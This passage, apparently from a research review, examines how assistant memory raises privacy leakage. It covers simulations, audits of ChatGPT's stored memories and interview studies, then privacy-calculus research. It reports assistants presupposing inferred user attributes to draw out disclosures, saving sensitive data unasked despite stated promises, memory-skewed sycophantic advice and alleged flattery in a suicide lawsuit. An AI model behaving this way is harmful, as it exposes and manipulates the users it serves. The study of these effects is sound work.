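After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without it, a difference that ranged from 5 to 8 percentage points across models. The average difference of six points is roughly one and a half extra attributes per user. Most of the leakage would have occurred even if the assistant had never read the record.

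Leakage can rise because a model guesses more often or because more of its guesses are right. GPT-5.6 Terra guessed 96% of attributes with memory and 94% without, but 68% of its guesses were right with memory, compared with 61% without. The other models showed the same pattern. Consulting memory mainly made the record a better basis for guesses the model would have made anyway.

Memory could reduce leakage at first. Users wrote about 218 words per session when the assistant remembered them and 249 when it didn't, presumably because they had less to explain again, so the record grew more slowly. With Qwen, leakage could be lower with memory for up to about half of the run. A short trial might therefore miss the effect or find the opposite. Length is also a poor measure of disclosure, because by the end, users whose assistant remembered them had written less and revealed more. Cox and colleagues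 found that people wrote no more to a chatbot that quoted their earlier answers about flossing, but this doesn't rule out an effect on what they revealed.

### From a hint to a fact in the record

Kaneko and colleagues explain the loop with the example of a shift worker. The first note in the record is only a cue, meaning that it makes some occupations more likely without naming one. The assistant then assumes the user works shifts, and the user agrees and adds a detail. The next summary includes that detail, which the assistant can build on in later replies.

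Dana's record grew in the same way. The assistant made a guess in its advice on sleeping after a night shift, and she confirmed it and also said where she works.

A presupposition is easier to let pass than a question. If the assistant had asked Dana whether she worked nights, she would have had to decide whether to tell it. But to object to the sleep advice, she would have had to interrupt a conversation about her tiredness to discuss the assistant's assumption. The philosopher David Lewis described in 1979 how people usually accept what a speaker takes for granted unless somebody objects. Kaneko and colleagues cite him to argue that simulated users who don't challenge a presupposition behave much as people do.

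The summary can then record an assistant's guess as fact if the user doesn't contradict it. The researchers told the summariser to record only what the user had said and to leave out the assistant's assumptions. Even so, roughly one in eight of the attribute values and cues in the summaries had come only from the assistant, and the user hadn't contradicted them.

Real memory records seem to contain mostly what users have told the assistant. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries were directly grounded in what the user had provided. The other 16% weren't necessarily guesses that users hadn't corrected, so this is only a loose check on the simulation.

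### After the assistant has replied

Being remembered did not seem to make the simulated users more open in general, because they disclosed about as much with memory as without it in the first message of each later session, before the assistant said anything. With memory, 21.2% of these opening messages stated the value of an attribute, compared with 20.5% without. The difference appeared in the messages after that, of which 18.5% stated a value with memory and 12.1% without. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, the two conditions were also almost the same (14.3% and 13.9%).

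The replies explain most of this. With memory, 38.1% of replies mentioned something about the user that came only from an earlier session. Without it, the assistant asked more open questions and more often made baseless assumptions (in 10.9% of replies, against 7.1% with memory). Memory therefore replaced some questions and baseless guesses with better-informed assumptions, which is also partly why an assistant with memory is pleasant to use.

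Most of the extra disclosures gave exact values for attributes the user had already hinted at. With memory, users first stated these values about twice as often (1.5 times per 100 messages, compared with 0.7 without it). For attributes the user had never hinted at, the rates were 0.6 with memory and 0.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern doesn't quite fit psychologists' usual distinction between breadth and depth. Dana's record, for example, went from irregular shifts to nights on a hospital ward, which is neither a new topic nor a more intimate one but reveals much more about who she is.

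To check that the mentions were responsible, Kaneko and colleagues took replies containing mentions from the conversations and had the simulated user answer either the original reply, a version with the mentions edited out, or a new reply written without memory. The user's next message stated a value 20.3% of the time after the original, 16.8% after the edited version and 15.9% after the reply without memory. Removing the mentions therefore eliminated about four fifths of memory's effect on the next message.

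Memory also increases leakage when users try not to reveal anything outright. In another set of simulations, the researchers told simulated users never to state or confirm an attribute, and a second model rejected any message that did. Leakage fell both with and without memory, but in every model it remained 5 or 6 points higher with memory. Typically, the memory record contained a cue, the assistant took it for granted in a later message, and the user didn't correct it. "Disclosure" is perhaps too strong a word for this, since the user may only have failed to object.

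### Does the loop reinforce itself?

When an assistant mentions something it remembers about a user, this might affect only the user's next message. But the effect could reinforce itself if the user's reply adds new details to memory, which the assistant then mentions in a later session, prompting further disclosures.

Kaneko and colleagues tested this by continuing the simulations for ten sessions while another model edited every reply. For each user, they randomly divided the attributes into three groups. The editor removed all mentions of attributes in the first group. For the second, it removed direct statements and requests for confirmation but kept presuppositions. It did not change mentions of the third.

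Users stated an attribute's value for the first time in 58 of every 1,000 cases when the editor left the mentions alone, and in 37 when it removed them all. This drop of 21 was 2.3 times the drop of about 9 that the researchers had calculated from the replays, assuming each mention affected only the next message. For users who never stated their attributes, the researchers counted first cues instead, and the drop was twice the prediction.

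Removing only statements and requests for confirmation reduced the figure from 58 to 50. Most of the drop came when the editor also removed presuppositions. A developer who only stops an assistant from saying "as a nurse, you..." would leave much of the loop intact.

Some of the excess may have nothing to do with memory, because a mention could prompt a disclosure a few messages later in the same session, and the replays covered only the next message. But the excess grew over the ten sessions, which is easier to explain if mentions also affect later disclosures through the record. The growth must eventually stop, because there are only 24 attributes and a user can disclose each for the first time only once.

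### Why correcting and refusing don't solve the problem

The simulated users often didn't object to wrong assumptions. About 3% of replies with memory carried forward a wrong value for a user attribute from an earlier session. Users corrected 31% of these errors and let nearly all the others pass. In 45% of cases the wrong value went into the new summary, and in 33% the model guessed it again when it next inferred the user's attributes.

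Correcting an error usually discloses the truth. If the assistant assumes that Dana is a nurse and she answers that she's a cleaner, she has disclosed her job. She could reveal less by saying only that she isn't a nurse. The simulation had 152 possible occupations, so ruling out one reveals little. But someone either has health insurance or doesn't, so correcting a wrong assumption about it always reveals the answer. The claim that users can't correct an assistant without disclosing the attribute is therefore strongest for attributes with few possible values.

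Refusing to discuss a subject can also reveal information, because people with something to hide have more reason to refuse. Among users told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had it. If 10 out of 100 users were uninsured, about 2 of those 10 would refuse, and so would about 6 of the 90 insured users. A refusal would therefore raise the chance that a user is uninsured from 10% to 25%.

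The models were more likely to guess that users were uninsured after a refusal. For uninsured users, the next guess about insurance was right 41% of the time after a refusal and 27% otherwise. For insured users, it was right 71% of the time after a refusal and 90% otherwise. Guesses about citizenship shifted similarly. A refusal can therefore expose people who have a sensitive attribute and lead the model to wrongly attribute it to people who don't.

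These figures are associations, since the researchers didn't decide who refused. Users who refused might have dropped more hints beforehand. What the users treated as sensitive depended on Claude's idea of what people hide, which may not match what people actually hide. Refusals are informative only because people refuse selectively. If Dana declined every question about her circumstances, whatever the answer, her refusals would give away nothing, but she would get less help.

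### Comparing the remedies

A provider can intervene in what users send, what the assistant stores or how it replies. Kaneko and colleagues compared remedies of all three kinds, using Qwen and DeepSeek as the assistants. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, based on the current session alone, and for coherence, or how well the reply fitted and built on what the user had said before.

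| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| Block messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| Block messages that state or hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Anonymise the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Anonymise the record | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
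| Tell the assistant not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

The filter that blocked hints as well as statements reduced leakage most, but replies were then no better than those given without memory. Real providers couldn't use this filter, because it checks each message against the user's true attributes. The researchers included both filters to see what very strict filtering could achieve.

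They anonymised text with a method by Robin Staab and colleagues, in which a model works out what the text reveals about its author and then rewrites the passages that reveal it. Rewriting the user's messages can hide information the assistant needs for the current request. Rewriting the summaries before storing them doesn't change the conversation, so replies stay helpful, but the assistant can't use the removed information later.

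The most successful compromise was to instruct the assistant that it could use "what the user asked for, tried, or preferred" in earlier sessions, but could not state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised that attribute in the current conversation. Leakage fell to the level without memory, helpfulness didn't fall, and coherence dropped only from 4.5 to 4.2. The assistant could remember that Dana likes dinners that take twenty minutes, but it wouldn't give her night-shift advice until she mentioned her shifts again.

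The ratings may understate how much the instruction worsens replies. Disability is one of the 24 attributes. Suppose a user who once mentioned using a wheelchair asks for ideas for a day in Rome, and the assistant suggests a walk with many stairs. Someone judging helpfulness from this session alone would see nothing wrong. The coherence rating should reflect such a mistake, but an average can hide a few serious failures among many replies that needed no personal details.

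The instruction also removes only the leakage that comes from consulting memory, so someone who obtained the record could still infer about half of the attributes. Anonymising the record reduced leakage slightly further, to 51%, but made replies less coherent. A provider worried mainly about a data breach might accept that trade-off.

A memory can also leave traces in a reply that doesn't mention it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier tries to tell from a model's output whether a particular memory was in the model's context. *InferPriv* (2026) tests routine messages that an assistant writes for a user when its memory contains clues to a sensitive attribute of that user and the message doesn't require those clues. For example, a letter to Dana's landlord could hint at the separation without mentioning it. Kaneko and colleagues counted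 a presupposition only if the advice would suit some users and not others, so their count could miss subtler traces of this kind.

### How robust is the result?

The gap between memory and no memory persisted when other models read the records. Someone who stole a record might use a stronger model than the assistant, so the researchers repeated the guessing with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Gemini guessed 66.3% of attributes correctly with memory and 58.5% without, while Kimi guessed 64.8% with memory and 57.3% without. In most cases, the instruction not to mention attributes still reduced leakage to about the same level as having no memory.

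The gap depended somewhat on how the memory was designed. It was smallest when the assistant received only the five earlier summaries most relevant to the user's message. A system that updated and deleted old entries had about the same gap as one that kept everything.

The size of the effect also depended on which model simulated the user. When the researchers replaced Claude with Mistral Small 4, both as the simulated user and in other tasks such as writing the requests, the gap grew from 6 to 11 points with Qwen and from 5 to 8 with DeepSeek. The loop appeared with both simulated users, but neither set of figures is a good estimate for people, since the swap nearly doubled the gap with Qwen.

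Real users would probably differ from the simulated ones. Claude saw the user's full list of attributes whenever it wrote a message, so it may have mentioned age or income more readily than someone thinking only about a problem would. It wrote requests to fit those attributes and covered many areas of life, whereas some people use an assistant mostly for code. A simulated user also has nothing to lose from a data breach and can't close the app when a reply feels intrusive.

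The simulated users didn't open up before the assistant had replied, which shows that mentions can draw out information without any growth in trust. But it doesn't show that people's trust stays the same, because nothing in the simulation gave the users a reason to become fonder or warier of the assistant. If Dana came to rely on her assistant over a year, she might well start conversations more frankly.

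### Eight people without a script

To see whether people react similarly, Kaneko and colleagues ran a pilot in which eight paid participants each had 30 sessions with DeepSeek about their own lives. The assistant's access to memory switched on or off every five sessions. Participants knew that it would vary but not when. The researchers tracked eight attributes, including age, income and occupation, and told participants not to state any of them directly.

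By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. For seven people, these included at least one attribute they didn't recall stating. Across all participants, the model first guessed 31 attributes correctly during periods with memory and 7 during periods without it. The difference went in the same direction for every participant, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 times. The four people who started without memory showed the same pattern, with 15 attributes first guessed correctly with memory and 3 without, so the difference wasn't just due to the easiest attributes coming out first while memory happened to be on.

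The comparison may overstate the effect. An attribute that the model inferred in session 7 with memory counts entirely as an effect of memory, even if the participant would have revealed it in session 12 anyway. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the model makes inferences earlier with memory than that it makes more of them in total. The difference was much smaller in the main simulation, which measured the final total.

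The pilot also gives some support to the idea that people leave assumptions uncorrected. Participants did not affirm, correct or refuse 80% of the mentions. They affirmed 11%, compared with 2% for simulated users under a similar restriction, even though they had been asked not to state these attributes. The strictly filtered simulations may therefore understate how readily people confirm what an assistant assumes. But paid participants trying to avoid naming their age or job are in an unusual situation, and some may have stayed silent because of the instruction.

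### Facts and secrets

Most of the 24 attributes are demographic, and not all of them are secrets. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how an assistant builds up a profile than of why people confide in it.

Presuppositions might work less well for emotional subjects. A person given advice for night workers may barely notice the assumption, but a person given advice for people in unhappy marriages probably will. Some might feel understood and say more, while others might deny the assumption or leave. We can't infer which response is more common from how the same users react to a remark about vehicle ownership.

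The leakage score also ignores errors that could hurt the user. A record that falsely describes Dana as unemployed looks more private than one that correctly names her job. It may be more private, but it is unlikely to leave her better off if a lender sees it.

Even so, the loop could help explain why memory seemed to have a larger effect with CareCall, which openly mentioned what it remembered, than in the DeepMind trial. The two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this. Nobody appears to have replicated the simulations yet. The most useful replication would give real users the same assistant with and without the instruction to avoid mentioning what it remembers.

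## What do assistants store about their users?

Most of what ChatGPT saves about its users is mundane, such as a preference for short answers or a project at work. But it also saves details about their illnesses, money troubles and other people, rarely at their request. The evidence comes from ChatGPT histories that users downloaded and gave to researchers. Unlike simulations, these histories show what an assistant saves when real people choose what to talk about.

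### What the donated histories contain

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users for their audit, mostly from the United States and Europe. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, to obtain a copy of them. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries about 65 of the 80 users. In conversations that produced at least one entry, it saved something after about one in eleven messages.

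Only 4% of the entries followed a detected request. The researchers detected requests by searching the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This search would miss someone who wrote "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and the terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. It could also mistake a question about how to save a file for a request. Still, users could have initiated half of the entries only if the search missed more than 900 requests.

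A larger analysis, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, supports the same conclusion. Garimella used a language model instead of keywords to label 12,112 entries from 766 users, and found signs of a request in only 0.6% of the entries.

In the smaller audit, 28% of entries contained personal data, most often names or details of someone's economic, social or cultural identity. The GDPR defines personal data so broadly that even a preference for short answers arguably counts if it is stored under a user's account, so the 28% is better understood as the share of entries with identifying details.

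About 7% of entries contained data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health, religion or sexuality. Health was the most common category, and ChatGPT had saved something about the health of 35% of participants. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labeled the entries. On a sample of 100 English entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time.

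The audit also found psychological information in 52% of entries, but the category is broad. It includes desires, and any preference or goal counts as a desire. Of the psychological entries, 73% contained a desire and only 14% an emotion, so emotions appeared in about 7% of all entries. One psychological entry records that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was. Others are much more intimate, such as a note that the user sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family.

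Most entries reflect what users wrote. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, but this is a loose measure because that history includes earlier memories. An old mistake in memory could therefore make a new entry look well grounded. The overlap with the message that triggered the entry was only 47%, although some of the remaining words came from earlier in the conversation.

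GPT-4o also judged whether each entry followed from the same history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries got low ratings only because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT had assumed slightly more than the user had said. For example, it noted that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands.

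Garimella found that about 65% of entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Some of the others list a user's drugs and doses, and one records missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing the house. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and checked only some of the labels by hand, so the examples are more reliable than the exact percentages.

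More than a quarter of the users in that analysis had entries that identified someone else. ChatGPT had saved children's names and ages, colleagues' opinions and the behaviour of former partners. These people usually don't know that the entries exist, so they can't ask anyone to delete them.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that warns users what ChatGPT might save and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it can turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about how to quit. In a test on about 36 messages, human raters judged that roughly nine in ten rewrites got an equally useful answer. But if a user hides a fact this way, the assistant can't use it to help them later, much as in the simulations that anonymised users' messages.

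Both analyses cover the individual notes that ChatGPT saves during conversations, not what its newer background process draws from past chats. Researchers may find that process harder to audit. Users can now review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and sources that ChatGPT can still use.

### OpenAI's changing policy on sensitive information

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024. According to Axios's *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), OpenAI told Axios at the time that it had steered ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had also designed the feature to refuse to save passwords and passport numbers. Dash and colleagues found the promise about sensitive information still on OpenAI's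 help page in January 2026.

Their audit suggests that ChatGPT often did not work as promised. They don't report how many of the most sensitive entries users had asked for, but their figures allow a rough estimate. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were in the most sensitive group, and only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. At least 60 or so of the most sensitive entries therefore had no detected request, assuming the labels are right.

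OpenAI may have meant something different by "sensitive" than the GDPR does. Dash and colleagues cite a longer list of subjects that ChatGPT must not save unless asked, including race and religion, but it comes from what appears to be a leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions, not a published policy. Passwords are more clearly sensitive, and Garimella found an entry containing the username and password from a student's database homework, and another containing a key to someone's web analytics account.

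OpenAI has since revised its help page, removing the promise not to save sensitive information proactively. OpenAI now warns that such information can appear in memory if users share it, and suggests a temporary chat without personalisation for anything they don't want ChatGPT to use or remember. The old promise still appears on another OpenAI help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

A user who reads the new wording can no longer expect ChatGPT to leave sensitive details out of memory, though the wording doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped training ChatGPT to avoid them. According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), users can connect ChatGPT to their medical providers, and conversations that use their medical records can now create memories if memory is on.

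Storing health information can help people. Axios describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the woman had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. ChatGPT would not have recommended the fifth if it had followed a strict rule against remembering health details.

### When a detail turns up in the wrong conversation

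The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asks whether information is passed on according to the norms of the setting where it was shared, an approach she calls contextual integrity. She doesn't treat some subjects as always private. The norms depend on what the information is, who it is about, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. Someone who tells her doctor about her depression may expect the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer.

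*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to interpret interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. The participants usually told an assistant what they needed, not what condition they had. For example, one asked ChatGPT for outings suitable for a wheelchair but had never named the condition that made the wheelchair necessary.

Seven participants welcomed an assistant that remembered such things because they no longer had to repeat them. A blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Memory can also make assistants more accessible to people who type slowly.

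But memory could also be irritating or off-putting when a detail appeared where it didn't belong. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant recommended a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even though no caregiver was there in the evening. When the same person asked about going out to dinner with a friend, the assistant said the idea didn't fit a diet they had discussed in separate conversations.

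In terms of contextual integrity, memory changed the terms of the disclosure, because the participant had shared a fact for one task and the assistant applied it to every task. For two participants, whether such reuse was acceptable depended mainly on relevance. One of them also wanted the assistant to explain where it had got a fact and why it was mentioning it.

A misplaced reminder may not always be a privacy problem. If an assistant mentions Dana's separation while helping her with a recipe, nobody learns anything new. Contextual integrity can still explain why she might object, since she shared the fact to get a letter written. But most of the participants' complaints were about wasted time and useless answers. The privacy problem is clearer if Dana's son is looking at the screen.

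Assistants also failed to use what people had told them. One helped a user with muscular dystrophy plan a diet but later, when the user felt unwell, suggested getting up and taking a walk. In such cases, the company holds the user's sensitive information, but the user doesn't get better advice for having shared it.

The interviews also help explain why some people disclose more to machines and others less. Six participants mainly thought of the assistant as a helper that didn't judge them, and disclosed more freely to it than to people. Three mainly thought of the company that stored the data, and disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted. Another participant used ChatGPT without an account because they feared its judgment and didn't want it to build a picture of them.

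Taheri and colleagues conclude that memory changed where disclosed information could end up but didn't change what people disclosed. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. The participant without an account was limiting what ChatGPT could learn over time, and another said they might share more if they could control what it kept. The researchers also couldn't compare what participants disclosed with what the same people would have disclosed without memory.

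The study had few participants, and they were more experienced with technology than most users. They could describe only the reminders they had noticed and remembered. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, sometimes offered examples from her own experience, which may have encouraged participants to tell similar stories.

In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from a wider range of backgrounds. The users saw ChatGPT's memory as more detailed and accurate than a person's, but also as unforgetting and unemotional. They thought being remembered, by a person or by ChatGPT, could help build a relationship. But most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT had stored about them, and they wanted to see and control it more easily.

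Their surprise makes sense if ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories without being asked. It also complicates the idea that people disclose more because they feel remembered. Many may not know how much the assistant remembers, so their openness can't be a response to the full record.

### How a record can hurt the person it describes

A detail that helps an assistant with one request can become a painful burden when it comes up in others. Harrison Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer who told ChatGPT about his divorce while planning summer travel. Del Rosario told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage for weeks and months afterwards. This is one man's account and doesn't show how common the problem is.

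A record can also reveal facts that its subject never stated. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study made media about blindness and used ChatGPT to process the transcripts. They couldn't recall telling ChatGPT that they were blind, but believed it had inferred this from the material. The inference was right, but a sighted person doing the same work could be wrongly recorded as blind. A model in Kaneko and colleagues' pilot also correctly inferred facts that most participants didn't remember stating.

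Facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at a named company and whose wife, Maria, is expecting their second child. Of 577 users with at least three memories, a language model rated 83% at medium risk of identification and 13 users at high risk. Nobody tried to identify these users, so the ratings are only estimates of how easily a stranger could do so.

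Someone who breaks into an account can read its memory record instead of years of chats. They could also get into other systems using details like the stored password and analytics key. Deleting the original conversation may not help, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately and may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Sharing an account can also expose what is stored. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants used a sibling's paid account, and wanted control only over who could get into their ChatGPT account.

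A court or government agency could also demand the information. OpenAI states in its health notice that it may disclose personal data to comply with a legal obligation. But neither the notice nor the stored passwords are evidence that anyone's memory record has leaked or reached a court.

The evidence on commercial targeting is also about what could happen. Garimella notes that a memory record contains much of what an advertiser would want, such as whether someone is in debt, looking for a job or trying to have a child. The analysis covered what ChatGPT had stored, not whether anyone used it to sell things. OpenAI promises in its health notice not to target ads using data synced from connected health accounts and not to sell users' personal data. The notice doesn't specify whether the advertising promise also covers memories created from conversations about the synced data.

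Memory can also distort advice without the user noticing. *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who mentions money worries and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot recommends better-paid jobs over more suitable ones, and the user never learns why. If Dana's assistant did this, a rent problem she had already solved might lead her to take a job she disliked.

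Taheri and colleagues' interviews include a real, though more visible, example. An assistant kept recommending the same wheelchair-taxi company to a participant who was planning a trip, even in answers where it wasn't relevant. The researchers also mention benchmarks for "memory-induced sycophancy", in which stored facts skew later answers. Garimella proposes measuring the effect by giving a model different invented memories, asking it the same questions and comparing the answers.

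The most serious allegations concern people in crisis. Harrison Dupré describes a lawsuit by the family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. The family argues that ChatGPT's flattery, humanlike manner, and use of expanded memory to create deeper intimacy made it more dangerous. Other people who became obsessed with ChatGPT, or whose partners did, also blame its April 2025 memory update. OpenAI has defended its safety work and says its newer models flatter users less.

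These accounts are a good reason to study how persistent memory affects vulnerable users, but they can't show how much of the harm memory caused. OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of the same model later that month, so people whose crises began that spring may have been reacting to the flattery, the memory or both.

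## Do people weigh the risks before they disclose?

People who expect more risk from disclosing tend to disclose less, but the benefits they expect seem to matter more. Most of the evidence concerns single decisions, such as whether to give a shop a phone number. The risk from an assistant's record depends partly on what the disclosures in it reveal together, and researchers have barely tested whether people take that into account.

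### Benefits against risks

The privacy calculus is the theory that people disclose when the benefits they expect exceed the risks they expect. In its simplest form, a person discloses if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is how likely the person thinks it is that something will go wrong, and L is how bad that would be. When Dana explains her late rent to the assistant, B is the value of a more convincing letter. On the other side is the chance that the wrong person learns about her separation, multiplied by how much she would mind. Nobody supposes that she works this out in numbers. The theory needs only that she discloses more readily when B rises and less readily when p or L does.

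All three quantities are expectations, so a company can change people's decisions by changing what they believe. *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* (Culnan and Armstrong, 1999) studied customers' willingness to let companies build profiles of them. When companies explicitly told customers they followed fair information practices, privacy concern no longer distinguished customers who were willing to be profiled from those who were not. Such a promise probably lowers p, whether or not the company keeps it. OpenAI's old promise not to save sensitive information unless asked could have reassured users in the same way.

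In a survey of more than 400 online consumers, those who most wanted companies to be open about their use of data were less willing to be profiled. A company that builds tools for inspecting personal data may therefore find that the people who most value these tools still decline personalisation. The survey doesn't show that openness makes people less willing to be profiled, and a page listing an assistant's memories could still help users who never thought to ask for one.

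Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, surveyed 369 people about giving personal information online. Privacy concerns made people less inclined to do so, but trust in the internet and personal interest in what it offered could together outweigh the perceived risk. The survey measured people's intentions, which are easier to keep consistent with their opinions than their behaviour is.

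Paying people doesn't always make them disclose more. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus*, a study of purchases from an unfamiliar seller, reports that money could reduce disclosure when the information had little relevance to the purchase. An offer of money should increase the benefit of disclosing, but it may also make people wonder why the seller wants the information so much.

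The privacy calculus is hard to refute if researchers infer what people expected from what they decided, because any decision then fits the theory. If someone discloses, for example, researchers can conclude that they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. To test the theory, researchers have to measure expectations separately and see whether they predict what people do.

### The privacy paradox

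Many people say they worry about privacy and then give their information away, a gap researchers call the privacy paradox. This gap alone doesn't contradict the privacy calculus, because someone can worry a lot and still think the benefit is worth it. It would count against the calculus if worried people disclosed just as much as unworried people who expect the same benefits.

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies with 75,269 participants from 34 countries. On average, people with more privacy concerns shared slightly less information and were more likely to protect themselves. However, they were no less likely to use social networks, the result that best fits the privacy paradox.

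In a 2020 meta-analysis, Yu and colleagues instead found no significant direct effect of privacy concern on disclosure, which they took as confirmation of the privacy paradox. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, object that a non-significant result can't show that an effect is absent. The direct effect also excludes any influence concern has through people's intentions to share, which is how one would expect an attitude to affect behavior. Yu and colleagues also reported that adding a direct link made their statistical model fit the data worse, which shouldn't happen and didn't when Dienlin and Sun reran the analysis.

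Yu and colleagues' data show a weak negative correlation between privacy concern and disclosure (r = −0.063) and a stronger one between perceived risk and disclosure (r = −0.165). If people were divided into a more worried half and a less worried half, the first correlation would mean that roughly 48% of the more worried half share more than the typical person, compared with 52% of the less worried half. For perceived risk, the figures would be about 45% and 55%. These differences are real, but knowing that someone worries about privacy would hardly help predict how much they tell an assistant.

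Whether such small effects count against the paradox depends on how large an effect must be to matter. Dienlin and Sun suggest ignoring correlations between −0.05 and 0.05. The 95% confidence interval from the 2017 meta-analysis (−0.18 to −0.07) lies outside that range. The interval from Yu and colleagues (−0.12 to −0.005) overlaps it, so Dienlin and Sun would suspend judgement on that result.

Poor measurement may hide part of the link between perceived risk and disclosure. For example, a survey might ask about privacy worries in general but about a specific disclosure, such as giving a shop a phone number. *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, by Peng and colleagues, reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus published between 2018 and 2023. Among studies that found no significant link between perceived risks and disclosure, 66% had mismatched measures, compared with 32% of those that found a link.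 The review also cites an analysis by Masur in which the choice of questions about concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in results.

In *Risky online self-disclosure in adolescents*, Sun, Ghazali and Abdul (2026) combined 13 studies and found that neither "benefit" nor "cost" factors significantly predicted risky disclosure. But the benefit factors included thrill-seeking, and the cost factors included anxiety and depression. An anxious teenager hasn't necessarily thought about what will happen if a photo spreads, so we can conclude little from this result about whether teenagers weigh risks.

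Measurement problems probably don't explain the whole gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour, because the gap also appears in records of what people did. *The Data Privacy Paradox and Digital Demand* compares survey answers from users of Alipay, a Chinese payment app, with the permissions they had given to other companies' services inside the app. Stated concern was unrelated to the number of permissions. The researchers rejected the explanations that people had answered unreliably or had given up on protecting themselves. Another possible explanation is that heavy users have more services to authorise and more reason to worry. Concern could then reduce how much each person shares, even though the most concerned people share as much as everyone else.

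This could also happen with assistants, since someone who has told ChatGPT a lot has more to be concerned about. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 305 papers. In a summary of the work, Luu and Harrison write that AI systems invert the usual calculus because concerned users often keep sharing. "Invert" seems too strong, since these users may simply find that the assistant's usefulness outweighs their concern.

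### Benefits now, costs later

The calculus assumes that people compare benefits and risks fairly even when they come at different times. Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, argues that they often can't. People lack information about what will happen to their data and couldn't process all of it if they had it. They also give extra weight to whatever happens immediately, which economists call present bias. A standard way to write this is

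U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here U is how good a choice looks now, u₀ is what it brings immediately, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what it brings in later periods. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, whose effect grows steadily with the delay, while β reduces everything later by the same proportion. If β is 1, there is no present bias, and if it is ½, everything later counts half as much.

Acquisti imagines a supermarket loyalty card in a world with four periods. Joining brings a discount worth 2 immediately, but then costs 1 in every later period because the shop uses the customer's data to charge more. Joining in the first period therefore loses 1 overall, and joining in the third gains 1. With δ set to 1, someone without present bias waits until the third period. To someone whose β is ½, joining immediately looks worth 2 − 3/2 = 0.5, and waiting until the third period looks worth (2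 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Because the two options seem equally good, this person may well join immediately and end up worse off.

Present bias can also make people put off protecting themselves. In another example, protection costs 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 8 in the third. Going without it in those periods leads to expected losses of 7, 9 and 15, each in the following period. Someone who counts future losses at half their value compares 5 with 3.5, then 6 with 4.5, then 8 with 7.5, and waits each time despite knowing that the danger is growing. People who foresee their own procrastination do somewhat better in this example, but even they wait until the second period.

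Present bias would explain how people can answer privacy surveys honestly and then act differently. Suppose a survey in January asks Dana whether she would spend an evening in March clearing out her assistant's record to avoid trouble in the summer. She discounts both the effort and the trouble because both are in the future, so she may sincerely say yes. In March, the effort is immediate and she discounts only the trouble, so she may not do it.

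The model shows only that present bias could produce the paradox. Acquisti chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and called for experiments over time to test it. Memory also differs from the loyalty card in the example because its benefits continue. If Dana's assistant remembers her shifts, she doesn't have to explain them every week. Present bias could then make her disclose too little, for instance if she skips filling in a long profile that would save her time later.

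### What people say they would tell a chatbot

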